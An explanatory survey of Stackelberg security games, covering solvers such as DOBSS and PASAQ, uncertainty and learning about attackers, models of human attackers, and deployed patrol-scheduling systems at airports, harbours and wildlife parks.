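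Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general. The older exact method merges all the types into one attacker whose move lists one target for each type, so it has to go through every combination of their responses. In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) avoid the merger with DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). This is the general solver from the earlier speed comparison, and it went into use at Los Angeles airport.

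Write π_l for the probability of type l and p_s for the probability of deployment s. The switch a_lt is 1 if type l strikes target t and 0 otherwise, k_l is the best expected payoff that type l can get, and Z is a very large constant. The program is:

maximise Σ_l π_l Σ_s Σ_t p_s a_lt U_d^l(s, t)

subject to:

- Σ_s p_s = 1, and p_s ≥ 0 for every s
- a_lt is 0 or 1, and Σ_t a_lt = 1 for every type l
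- 0 ≤ k_l − Σ_s p_s U_a^l(s, t) ≤ (1 − a_lt) Z for every l and t

As in ERASER, the last line ensures that each type strikes a best response.

Each type has his own set of switches, and no constraint combines the switches of different types. Separating the types this way doesn't change the solution, because a type's best target depends only on the defence and his own payoffs. A list of targets, one for each type, is best for the merged attacker exactly when every entry is best for its own type. If one entry weren't, changing it alone would raise the merged attacker's total payoff.

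The objective still multiplies two unknowns, p_s and a_lt. DOBSS replaces each product with a single unknown, z_lst. For each type, the z values for deployment s must add up to p_s, so all the types face the same defence. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

With ten types and 100 targets, DOBSS needs 1,000 switches, while the older method would need 10^20 lists. In the worst case the solver may still have to try every combination of switches, but it can usually rule out many at once.

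Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a security robot visits two houses in some order and a robber picks one house to rob. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS handled 14 in under 400 seconds. Even ASAP, a heuristic, was slower than DOBSS, and it wrongly reported that no solution existed in up to a fifth of the games with seven houses.

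### Telling different types different things

A leader who learns the type after acting may still be able to use it. Xu, Freeman and colleagues, in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which a leading firm has one research team and two products. A start-up plans to compete on product 1 with probability 0.55 and on product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm gets 1 if the start-up stays out of the market and 0 otherwise.

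The first type of start-up stays out if the team works on product 1 at least two-thirds of the time. The second stays out if the team works on product 2 at least half the time. The firm can't deter both types, so it deters the first and gets 0.55.

Suppose instead that it splits the team's time evenly, which deters the second type. When it meets the first type, it sends a warning whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. A start-up that receives the warning works out that the team is on product 1 with probability two-thirds, and stays out. The warning goes out three-quarters of the time, so the firm gets 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45, or about 0.86. (The paper's figure of 0.875 is for equally likely types.)

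A railway could do something similar with fare dodgers by making different announcements at different stations, since a traveller's type includes their starting station. Xu and colleagues show that a linear program finds the best combination of strategy and signals in general Bayesian games, even though finding the best strategy without signals is NP-hard. In security games, finding the best combination is also NP-hard, apart from a special case. In zero-sum games, signals don't help.

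### More types than a solver can list

An expert may find it more natural to say that a target is worth "about 5, give or take 2" than to describe a handful of types. In *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe let the defender use a continuous distribution for each payoff, which amounts to infinitely many types. DOBSS could handle only about ten types with up to five actions for each player.

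Their best method samples up to 10,000 attackers from the distributions. It starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a small amount of guard time wherever this most improves the defender's average payoff. To do this quickly, it records each sampled attacker's best and second-best targets and how much extra coverage would make him switch.

In more than 90 per cent of cases with five targets and one guard, this greedy method found the best defence of any method tested. Planning for the average value of each payoff did very badly, often worse than guarding every target equally. The targets in these games all had similar payoffs, which favours equal coverage and means a small error can easily change the attacker's choice. Still, an agency plans on averages when it asks its experts for a single number per target.

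### Guarding against a range

Probabilities for an attacker's payoffs may be as hard to estimate as the payoffs themselves. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) uses only the lowest and highest plausible values of each payoff. The defender then looks for the defence whose worst outcome within those ranges is best.

For a given defence, each target has a lowest and a highest expected payoff for the attacker. Let R be the largest of the lowest payoffs, which he can be sure of getting from at least one target. He might attack any target whose highest payoff is at least R, and the defender has to plan for the most harmful of those attacks.

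To find out whether she can guarantee herself a payoff of G, the algorithm gives each target the smaller of two amounts of coverage:

- enough to make an attack there acceptable, (G − U_d^u(t)) / (U_d^c(t) − U_d^u(t))
- enough to bring the attacker's highest possible payoff there below R, which takes just over (U_a^u(t) − R) / (U_a^u(t) − U_a^c(t)), with his payoffs at the top of their ranges

(The printed formulas give one minus these amounts, which can't be right.) The algorithm tries each target as the one that sets R, adjusting the coverage so that no other target's lowest payoff exceeds R. G is achievable if the total coverage is no more than the number of guards for at least one of these choices. A binary search then finds the highest achievable G. The running time grows only with the square of the number of targets, so this kind of uncertainty is much easier to handle than a list of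 types.

In the game where the defender loses 20 if an attack on D succeeds, suppose she knows only that D is worth between 2 and 5 to the attacker. She would have to guard D 79 per cent of the time to make an attack there acceptable to her, but only 14 per cent of the time to deter him from attacking it. The table compares her best defence with those of defenders who know more or less than she does.

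| What she knows about his values | A | B | C | D | Loss she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them exactly (D is worth 2) | 61% | 35% | 3% | 0 | 3.87 |
| A, B and C exactly, D between 2 and 5 | 57% | 29% | 0 | 14% | 4.29 |
| Nothing | 33% | 0 | 0 | 67% | 6.67 |

The last row is her maximin strategy, which uses only her own payoffs and gives her the best guaranteed result wherever he strikes. Knowing even a rough range for his payoff at one target helps her a lot in this example, because she can then move most of the guard's time away from D.

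### Minimising regret

A worst-case defence can put guards on a target where they do little good. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

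The attacker's payoff at each target could be anything from 0 to 10 if the target is unguarded, and from −4 to 0 if it is guarded. The best worst-case defence keeps the guard at target 1, which guarantees the defender at least −6. But guarding target 1 raises her payoff by only 1 if it is attacked. If the attacker wants target 2, she gets −6, when she could have had 5 by guarding that target instead.

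The difference of 11 is the defender's regret, which is the payoff she could have had if she had known the attacker's payoffs, minus the payoff she gets. Nguyen and colleagues choose the defence that minimises her largest possible regret. This defence guards the three targets 34, 44 and 22 per cent of the time and keeps her regret to at most 6.2. Her worst expected payoff falls only from −6 to −6.66.

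Regret is harder to compute than the worst case because the defender has to compare her defence with every alternative under every possible set of payoffs. One algorithm starts with a few of these comparisons and finds the best defence for them. It then searches for the comparison in which that defence has the most regret, adds it to the list, and repeats. The same calculation can help the defender decide what to ask the experts, since some payoffs have little effect on her regret however uncertain they are.

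### Errors in carrying out and observing the defence

The coverage may also be uncertain, because a guard may arrive late or the attacker may misjudge how often the guards come. In the earlier game where the defender loses only 1 if an attack on C succeeds, the cautious defence puts the guard at A 62.5 per cent of the time. The attacker then expects 3.75 from attacking A and prefers C, which gives him 4.

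If the attacker watches for too short a time and believes that the guard is at A only 59 per cent of the time, he expects a payoff of 4.1 there, so he attacks A and the defender loses 3.75. If the guard misses some shifts and really is there only 59 per cent of the time, she loses 4.1. An error of 2.5 percentage points in the coverage of A is enough to make A as attractive as C.

In *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, Yin, Jain and colleagues plan for errors in both the coverage and the attacker's estimate of it. Their program, RECON, assumes a limit on each error and picks the defence with the best result when errors within those limits do the defender as much harm as possible. In a zero-sum game she can ignore the attacker's misjudgements, because the equilibrium mix protects her wherever he strikes, but she still has to plan for missed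 shifts.

### Attackers and defenders who dislike risk

Even with known payoffs and exact coverage, the result of an attack may depend on chance. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* models players who dislike this kind of risk. One way to value a reward that takes the value x_k with probability p_k is

value = −(1/θ) ln Σ_k p_k exp(−θ x_k)

where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose a snare earns a poacher 10 if elephants pass and nothing if they don't, and they pass half the time. The average is 5, but with θ = 0.1 the snare is worth only 3.80 to him, so he would rather have a certain 4.

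Such a poacher can reduce his risk by spreading snares over several sites, since elephants that aren't at one site may be at another. If his options differ enough in how they depend on chance, he has exactly one best mixture, and it changes smoothly as the defender changes her patrols. The trouble with ties then disappears. Other common ways of measuring risk don't guarantee this.

The paper tested the approach on 1,592 elephant locations from Lobéké National Park, using the earliest 70 per cent to choose patrols and the rest to evaluate them. Patrols that allowed for the poacher's aversion to risk did about as well as, or better than, those that ignored it. The gains were largest when the poacher was strongly averse to risk and each patrol covered one target, and close to zero when each patrol could cover several. The test assumed that the defender knew how much the poacher disliked risk,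 which may be as hard to learn as what he wants.

### Learning from attacks

A defender who sees many attacks can use them to work out the attacker's payoffs. If he strikes a target, his expected payoff there is at least as high as at any other target. She knows the coverage, so each comparison gives her a linear inequality in his unknown payoffs, which rules out some of their possible values.

In the game where D is worth between 2 and 5 to the attacker, the defender loses 20 if he hits it. She guards A 56 per cent of the time and B the rest, so he expects 4.4 at A, 3.36 at B and 4 at C. If he attacks A, D is worth at most 4.4 to him, and if he attacks D, it is worth at least 4.4. By changing the odds and repeating the test, she can halve the remaining range each time. She can't test values below 3.87 because his best alternative to D is always worth at least that much to him, but D needs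 no guard if it is worth less than that.

Learning what the attacker wants can cause the defender large losses. Each time he responds by attacking D, she loses 20, which is 15.7 more than with the safe defence. Knowing D's value exactly would save her at most 0.41 per attack, so she would need at least about 38 attacks to make up for that extra loss.

Letchford and colleagues gave the first algorithm for learning the best commitment in this way. It divides the leader's mixed strategies into regions, one for each response by the follower. If two strategies lead to different responses, a boundary lies between them, and the leader can find it by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Once she knows the boundaries, she can find the best strategy in each region with a linear program, as she would if she knew the follower's payoffs.

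The number of tests grows with the number of pure strategies, which is a problem in security games because the defender can have trillions of possible deployments. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) presents a method that needs no prior information about the attacker and uses a number of tests that grows polynomially with the number of targets.

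*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) further reduces the number of attacker responses the defender must observe. With n targets and payoffs that take L bits to write down, its method needs on the order of n³L responses, compared with n^6.5 L for the method by Blum and colleagues. Doubling the number of targets therefore multiplies the requirement by eight instead of about 90.

Each test needs at least one attack, and the attacker has to learn the new odds before he can respond to them. Rangers who find snares every week may be able to collect enough responses, but an airport that has never been attacked can't.

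### When the attackers keep changing

The learning methods above assume that the same attacker, or at least the same type, keeps coming back. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study a defender who faces a different attacker in each of T rounds. She knows the payoffs of k possible types, but the types can arrive in any order, including the order that is worst for her. Her regret is the total payoff she would have got from the best fixed mixed strategy in hindsight, minus the total she actually got.

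In the game with two possible values for D, the best fixed strategy depends on whether the second type makes up more than about 2.6 per cent of the attackers. The defender doesn't know that share in advance, so she keeps a score for each candidate strategy and gradually favours the ones that would have done best so far. She needs only a finite list of candidates, because within any region of strategies where every type's response stays the same, one of the region's corners is best or very nearly so.

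If she learns each attacker's type after the attack, her regret grows roughly as n√(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If she sees only which target he struck, it grows faster, roughly as nkT^(2/3), because an attack on A could have come from either type. Her average regret per round goes to zero in both cases, but halving it takes about four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

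*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* also allows attackers' types and attack intensities within a round to be correlated in any way. For example, a drought might bring out more poachers of one kind and lead each of them to set more snares.

The defender may also have side information, such as the weather or the day's traffic, that affects what both players want to do. Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, prove that no algorithm can drive the defender's average regret to zero if an adversary chooses both the side information and the attackers. An algorithm can do so if either the side information or the choice of attackers is random.

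Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, improve the regret of a defender who sees only the attacker's action, so that it grows with √T instead of T^(2/3). This is nearly the best possible rate. The guarantees are for long sequences of attacks and are not very informative for a defender who sees only a few dozen.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

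All these learning methods assume that the attacker strikes whichever target is best for him at the time. But if he expects to attack again, he may do better by imitating another type of attacker.

In the original game, where the defender loses 2 from an attack on D, suppose the attacker cares only about C, which is worth 4 to him. If he acts on that preference, she soon learns it and guards C almost every day, so he gets almost nothing. But if he attacks as though his values were the usual 10, 6, 4 and 2, she settles on the usual mix, which guards C one day in 31. He then attacks C and gets 3.87 on average. Attacking C doesn't reveal his real values, because an attacker with the usual values would find C exactly as attractive as A or B.

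Her loss rises from almost zero to 3.87, a level she could have guaranteed without learning anything. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) find that manipulation normally has this result, because the defender ends up learning her maximin strategy.

Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender's best commitment against that type gives her at least her maximin payoff, because she could always have chosen the maximin strategy. This guarantee holds only while he keeps up the pretence, and he can do more damage by dropping it. For example, an attacker with the usual values could strike only C until she guards it almost every day, then strike A and take 10.

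Pretending can also hurt the attacker, who may have to attack targets he doesn't want while the defender is learning. He also has to choose which type to imitate. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that he can compute the best payoffs to fake, or very nearly the best, even when there are infinitely many to choose from.

The main proposed remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which mixed strategy she will use after each pattern of behaviour, chosen knowing that the attacker may lie. In the example, she only needs to guard C slightly more against an attacker who appears to have the usual values, so that C is a little less attractive than A or B. An attacker who really had those values would then never strike C. One who is only pretending to have them can gain about 3.87 by striking C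 once, but this reveals what he wants, and she can guard C from then on.

Designing a policy is harder when the attacker has many types to imitate. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding the best policy is intractable in several versions of the general problem. For security games with a finite list of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm, and they offer a heuristic for when the defender can't list the types. Against simulated attackers, their policies did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation.

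A defender can also avoid the problem by not learning from attacks. In the game where she loses 20 from a successful attack on D, the defence for a D worth between 2 and 5 to the attacker depends only on that range, so he can't change it by pretending. With this defence, she loses at most 0.41 more per attack than she would if she knew the true value.

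## What if the attacker does not choose optimally?

So far the attacker has always struck a target with the highest expected payoff, but real attackers misjudge odds and follow hunches. Whether their mistakes help or hurt the defender depends on how closely her losses match the attacker's gains.

In the original four-target game, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so if she plays the equilibrium mix, his mistakes can only lower her average loss. In the version where she loses 20 if D is lost, the same mix leaves D unguarded. If he attacks D by mistake, his gain falls by 1.87 and her loss rises by 16.13.

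### Quantal response

The usual model of an error-prone attacker is quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. The attacker chooses better targets more often, but not always. If U_t is his expected payoff at target t, he strikes it with probability

q_t = exp(λU_t) / Σ_s exp(λU_s)

where the sum covers all the targets. The number λ measures how precisely he chooses. At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows he concentrates on his best options. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

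The table applies this to the equilibrium mix.

| λ | Share of attacks on D | Average loss, original game | Average loss if D costs her 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.40 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.65 | 5.74 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.78 | 4.66 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Perfect attacker | 0 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If the modeller multiplies every payoff by ten, they must divide λ by ten to get the same predictions. A λ from one game therefore can't simply be carried over to another.

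### Computing a defence against a quantal attacker

Against a perfect attacker, the defender can fix the target he strikes and solve a linear program. A quantal attacker may strike any target, and each probability depends on the whole defence. Her average payoff is

Σ_t exp(λU_a(t)) U_d(t) / Σ_t exp(λU_a(t))

The defender's expected payoff is now a fraction with the coverage probabilities in exponents in both the numerator and the denominator. It can have several peaks, so an algorithm that climbs from one starting point may miss the highest. BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), the first algorithm for this problem in security games, climbed from many starting points and kept the best result, but this did not guarantee finding the highest peak.

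Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replaced the climb with a binary search called PASAQ:

1. Guess a payoff r halfway between the highest and lowest possible values.
2. Ask whether any defence achieves at least r. This is true if r times the bottom sum, minus the top sum, can be zero or less, so the division disappears.
3. To answer that question, replace each curve with K straight segments, which gives a mixed-integer linear program.
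4. Raise the lower limit to r if the answer is yes, or cut the upper limit to r if it is no, and repeat.

If the payoff could lie anywhere in a range of 20, 11 rounds narrow it to within 0.01. The straight segments add an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

When guards can go anywhere, a change of variables makes the question in step 2 convex, meaning it has no false peaks. A related algorithm, GOSAQ, can then get as close to the best defence as the user likes in polynomial time. Unlike PASAQ, it loses this guarantee when schedules restrict the guards. In tests with more than ten segments, PASAQ's defences were almost as good as GOSAQ's. PASAQ handled 200 targets and 12,000 permitted deployments in under four minutes. The US Coast Guard adopted it for its patrols in Boston.

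### Guards and treasures

To find out how people choose, researchers built an online game modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Guards protect three of the eight gates in the game, and the player picks one to open. The screen shows the chance that each gate has a guard and what the player could win or lose by opening it.

The benchmark was COBRA, from *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010). Like the robust Stackelberg equilibrium described earlier, COBRA assumes the attacker may choose any target whose payoff is within ε of the best, and prepares for the one that would harm the defender most. It can also allow for anchoring, the tendency of people who have seen little of the defence to think the targets are more equally guarded than they are.

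In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) compared COBRA with BRQR and several other defences. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 80 to 91 people played each game. Players got 50 cents plus a cent for every point, and the average bonus was $1.45 for 40 games.

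In about two-thirds of games, the player did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff. BRQR did significantly better than DOBSS, which plans for an attacker who always chooses optimally, in six of seven sets of payoffs. BRQR also beat COBRA in five of the seven, though one of those five results was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Neither was clearly better in the other two.

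COBRA's weakness was its sharp cut-off. In one game, a gate offered the player a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, so COBRA treated it as safe and guarded it at most 5 per cent of the time, but about 10 per cent of players opened it. The same problem can arise in the four-target game. With ε set at 1.8, COBRA leaves D unguarded because D's payoff is 1.87 below the attacker's best payoff, however much D matters to the defender.

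Quantal response predicted individual choices no better than the perfect-attacker model, because the same gate is the most likely choice under both. It predicted the distribution of choices across the gates much better, and the defender's average loss depends on that distribution. Models based on prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains, predicted even fewer individual choices correctly.

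### People dislike guards more than the arithmetic says

Players were also drawn to the least-guarded gate, even when it paid badly. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, built a model around this kind of rule of thumb. In subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker doesn't multiply payoffs by probabilities. He adds up three things with separate weights:

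Û_t = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward if unguarded + w₃ × penalty if guarded

This score replaces U_t in the quantal response formula, with λ set to 1. The weights come from maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the values that make the players' observed choices most probable. The likelihood has a single peak, so standard software can find it.

With data from 33 players in ten games, SUQR's weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten extra percentage points of coverage therefore reduce a gate's odds of being chosen, relative to any other gate, by 63 per cent, and one extra point of reward raises them by 45 per cent. In a statistical test on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions were consistent with the players' choices in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

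With these weights, SUQR predicts that 56 per cent of attacks against the equilibrium mix in the four-target game go to C and 37 per cent to D, because C and D are almost never guarded. Ordinary quantal response with λ = 1 predicts only 5 per cent for D. If losing D costs the defender 20, her predicted average loss is 9.83 under SUQR and 4.66 under the ordinary model. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although the exact figures are only illustrative because the weights come from a game with more gates and more guards.

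### A defence without a model of the attacker

The alternative is to limit the damage from mistakes without predicting which ones the attacker will make. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an algorithm called MATCH that does this. If q is the attacker's best target, MATCH requires for every other target t (unless t always has a guard) that

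U_d(q) − U_d(t) ≤ β × (U_a(q) − U_a(t))

If the attacker deviates from his best choice, MATCH limits the defender's loss to at most β times the payoff he gives up. Within that limit, it maximises her payoff against a perfect attacker. At β = 0 it gives the same worst-case guarantee as the maximin strategy, and with a very large β it gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. MATCH limits her loss for mistakes of any size, whereas COBRA does so only for mistakes up to a cut-off.

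In the game where the defender loses 20 at D, the equilibrium mix breaks the rule for any β below about 8.6, because an attacker who switches to D lowers her payoff by 16.13 and his own by only 1.87. MATCH therefore moves some of the guard's time to D. The next table compares five defences in this game.

| Defence | Guard's time at A, B, C, D (%) | Loss, perfect attacker | Loss, quantal (λ = 1) | Loss, SUQR |
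|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 61, 35, 3, 0 | 3.87 | 4.66 | 9.83 |
| Best against quantal | 60, 30, 0, 11 | 4.22 | 4.54 | 5.79 |
| Best against SUQR | 46, 22, 0, 32 | 5.45 | 5.12 | 4.37 |
| MATCH, β = 5 | 57, 29, 0, 14 | 4.29 | 4.56 | 5.24 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 44, 7, 0, 49 | 5.59 | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Planning for the quantal attacker gains the defender only 0.12 if the attacker is quantal, and loses 0.35 if he chooses perfectly. Planning for the SUQR attacker gains much more if the model is right and loses more if it is wrong. MATCH with β = 5 is never the best of the five, but it is never more than 0.87 worse than the best. With β = 1 it does badly against both of the more precise attackers. MATCH doesn't require a model of the attacker, but the defender still has to choose β.

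### Fitted models against robust defences

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH, with β fixed at 1, against BRQR in 8,823 games with 363 online players. Nguyen and colleagues then tested SU-BRQR, the best defence against an SUQR attacker, in 11,102 games with 547 people. The table shows how many sets of payoffs led to one defence doing significantly better than the other.

| Players and game | Fitted defence | Robust defence | Fitted better | No clear difference | Robust better |
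|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 8 gates | BRQR | MATCH | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Online, 8 gates | SU-BRQR | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online, 8 gates | SU-BRQR | MATCH with SUQR weights and tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | SU-BRQR | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online, 24 gates | SU-BRQR, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online, 24 gates | SU-BRQR, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

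The first row is mostly evidence against one model, BRQR, rather than against modelling in general. The players' choices were inconsistent with BRQR's predictions in 83 of the 100 sets of payoffs. A better λ might have helped, so Pita and colleagues fitted a separate one to each of 15 sets. The values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH was still significantly better in eight sets and never significantly worse. But all 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had already won, so this second test is little evidence of how a well-tuned BRQR would do overall.

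SUQR reversed the result, but the third row suggests that the two approaches are not entirely rivals. Most of SU-BRQR's lead disappeared once MATCH used the same subjective utilities and a β chosen with the same model. Much of the gain seems to have come from accounting for people's tendency to avoid guards, which either kind of defence can do. Nguyen and colleagues picked sets of payoffs in which the defences differed noticeably, so the margins in a typical game are probably smaller.

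A defender with plenty of data on her own attackers has good reason to fit a model of how they choose. If she has to take the model's weights from someone else's experiment, there is a stronger case for a robust defence, or for a mixture of the two approaches.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, argue that there is no consensus on which model of human error fits best. They train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from her coverage, without assuming any such model. The attackers were simulated, and the training data was 5,000 examples per game, each with the exact average payoff.

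### Do paid players stand in for real attackers?

The players in these experiments were mostly online workers, and some earlier players were college students. They risked a few cents, saw the exact odds on a screen and chose within minutes. A terrorist group may spend months on one attack, argue over the plan and call it off. It also has to estimate the odds itself, which could make its choices worse.

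In the most direct attempt to check whether this matters, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit to play the eight-gate game. The experts chose more precisely than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were still far from perfect. SU-BRQR did better than DOBSS against them in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19, even though its weights came from online workers.

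This is useful evidence that expertise doesn't remove the errors. But the experts were analysts playing the same small game, so the experiment did not test the effect of different stakes or a different setting. The fitted weights also did not transfer well between groups. The weight on coverage was −9.85 for the original players, −11.0 for the experts and −15.29 for online workers facing 24 gates. In all three groups it was negative and dominated the other two weights, so an agency could reasonably rely on the general pattern but should be wary of the exact values.

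Yang and colleagues accept that neither the laboratory conditions nor the players match those in a real deployment. They suggest starting with cautious settings, close to those for an attacker who chooses optimally, and adjusting them as evidence comes in.

Attackers who return also learn from experience, so SHARP, a later model for repeated games, extends SUQR by making a target more or less attractive depending on how earlier attacks on similar targets turned out. How people weigh probabilities is also unsettled. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that adding a curved weighting of probabilities to SUQR improved its predictions, but the players' weighting contradicted the one prospect theory describes.

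### Ties and nearly perfect attackers

A defence that relies on how the attacker breaks ties can do worse than planned even against a nearly perfect attacker. In the version of the four-target game where the defender loses only 1 if C is lost, her loss is 0.97 only if the attacker picks C. A quantal attacker strikes A, B and C equally often, however large λ is, because they give him the same expected payoff. As λ grows, her average loss approaches 2.90.

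Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study this effect in cyber deception, where a defender places decoy systems on a network to trap intruders. Their larger network has 16 machines and devices with real, published vulnerabilities. Several are copies of each other, so ties are common. In the main game, the defender's payoff in the Stackelberg solution is −76.92, but it falls to about −77.4 against quantal attackers. With an older scoring system for the vulnerabilities, the drop is about 17 points.

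Planning for a quantal attacker did better than the Stackelberg defence in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ. The margins in the main game were 0.03 to 0.49 points, or less than 1 per cent. The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175 per cent come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs, and are hard to reconcile with the main result. All the attackers were simulated, and the comparison didn't include MATCH.

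In this model, the defender does worse against a moderately imprecise attacker than against a nearly perfect one. On the smaller network, her best achievable payoff was −47.34 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1), −51.19 at λ = 0.5, and close to −48.94 against a nearly perfect one. A moderately imprecise attacker still finds valuable targets, but the defender can't steer him as reliably towards the targets she would prefer.

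Rahman and colleagues also tested a defence planned for λ = 2 against attackers who follow other rules. It beat the Stackelberg defence by up to 1.08 points when the attacker chose, from the nearly optimal targets, the one that hurt the defender most. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the Stackelberg defence against attackers who usually or always picked the single target attacked in the Stackelberg solution.

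## What happened when computed defences were used in the field?

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer program to decide where to put checkpoints and dog teams. Other agencies then tried similar programs, many of them from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California (USC). The table lists the six best-known systems.

| System | User | What it schedules | Method | Reported use |
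|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog teams | DOBSS | 2007 to 2017, including a successor |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Marshals on international flights | ASPEN | From 2009, end date unclear |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Extra security activities at airports | General-purpose Stackelberg solvers | Tested at one airport |
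| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in harbours | Quantal response, with patrol flows for ferries | 2011 to 2017 |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Ticket inspections on the Metro | Compact model of patrol routes | Trials |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers | Foot patrols | Predictions learned from patrol records | Field tests, then use in Cambodia from 2019 |

### Airports, flights and harbours

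ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) scheduled vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe, Jain and colleagues) explains that the system accounted for several types of attacker. It produced a set of probabilities for each hour. In an example from Tambe's *Game Theory and Security* (2022), dog teams go to terminals 2, 5 and 6 at 8 a.m. with probability 0.17, and to terminals 3, 5 and 7 with probability 0.33.

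IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) assigned air marshals to international flights. US airlines operated about 29,000 flights a day in 2009, according to the Government Accountability Office. IRIS used the ASPEN solver to handle the huge number of possible assignments. It calculated each flight's value from its attributes, so experts didn't have to rate thousands of flights one by one.

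The airport police and the air marshals each evaluated their system for six months. Tambe reports that IRIS, the air marshals' system, did better than an expert human scheduler in its evaluation. The evaluation compared schedules, so it doesn't show whether either kind stopped an attack.

PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) began scheduling U.S. Coast Guard patrols in Boston in April 2011 and later in New York. The Coast Guard didn't have enough boats to protect its ports around the clock, so PROTECT varied when each patrol started, the order in which the boat visited its targets, and what the crew did at each one.

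Tambe compares Boston patrols on each day of the week before and after PROTECT, and concludes that the patrols became less predictable and covered the port better with less effort. He also reports a 350 per cent increase in the defender's expected utility. That percentage is much weaker evidence, because it depends on where the modeller puts zero on the payoff scale.

In the four-target game, replacing a fixed guard at A with the equilibrium mix raises the defender's payoff from −6 to −3.87. Adding 7 to all the defender's payoffs would leave the best defence unchanged, but the same switch would then raise her payoff from 1 to 3.13, an increase of 213 per cent.

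The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. Such a team can notice patterns that a formula misses, though its members may not think like real attackers.

GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) had a broader task because the TSA protects more than 400 airports and its staff can carry out hundreds of different security activities besides screening passengers. Around 2012 the agency was testing GUARDS at an undisclosed airport and planned to use it nationwide if the test succeeded. Tambe's 2022 review of the deployments leaves GUARDS out, so the national rollout may never have happened.

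### Why success is hard to measure

Attacks on airports and ferries are too rare to show whether a defence works. Suppose an airport faces a 2 per cent chance of an attack each year, and new patrols halve that chance. The probability of ten years without an attack rises from 82 to 90 per cent. Ten years without an attack is likely either way, so it is very weak evidence that the patrols work.

Deterrence is also hard to measure because the police have no record of an attacker who sees a patrol and gives up. If he attacks somewhere else, the patrol looks successful even though it may have prevented no harm overall.

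Agencies can count the offenders they catch, but the count depends on both the number of offenders and the share of them that patrols catch. In January 2009, for example, officers at the Los Angeles airport found guns on six days, including 16 handguns and 1,000 rounds of ammunition on one of those days. These finds show that the checkpoints caught people carrying weapons, but not that other checkpoints would have caught fewer.

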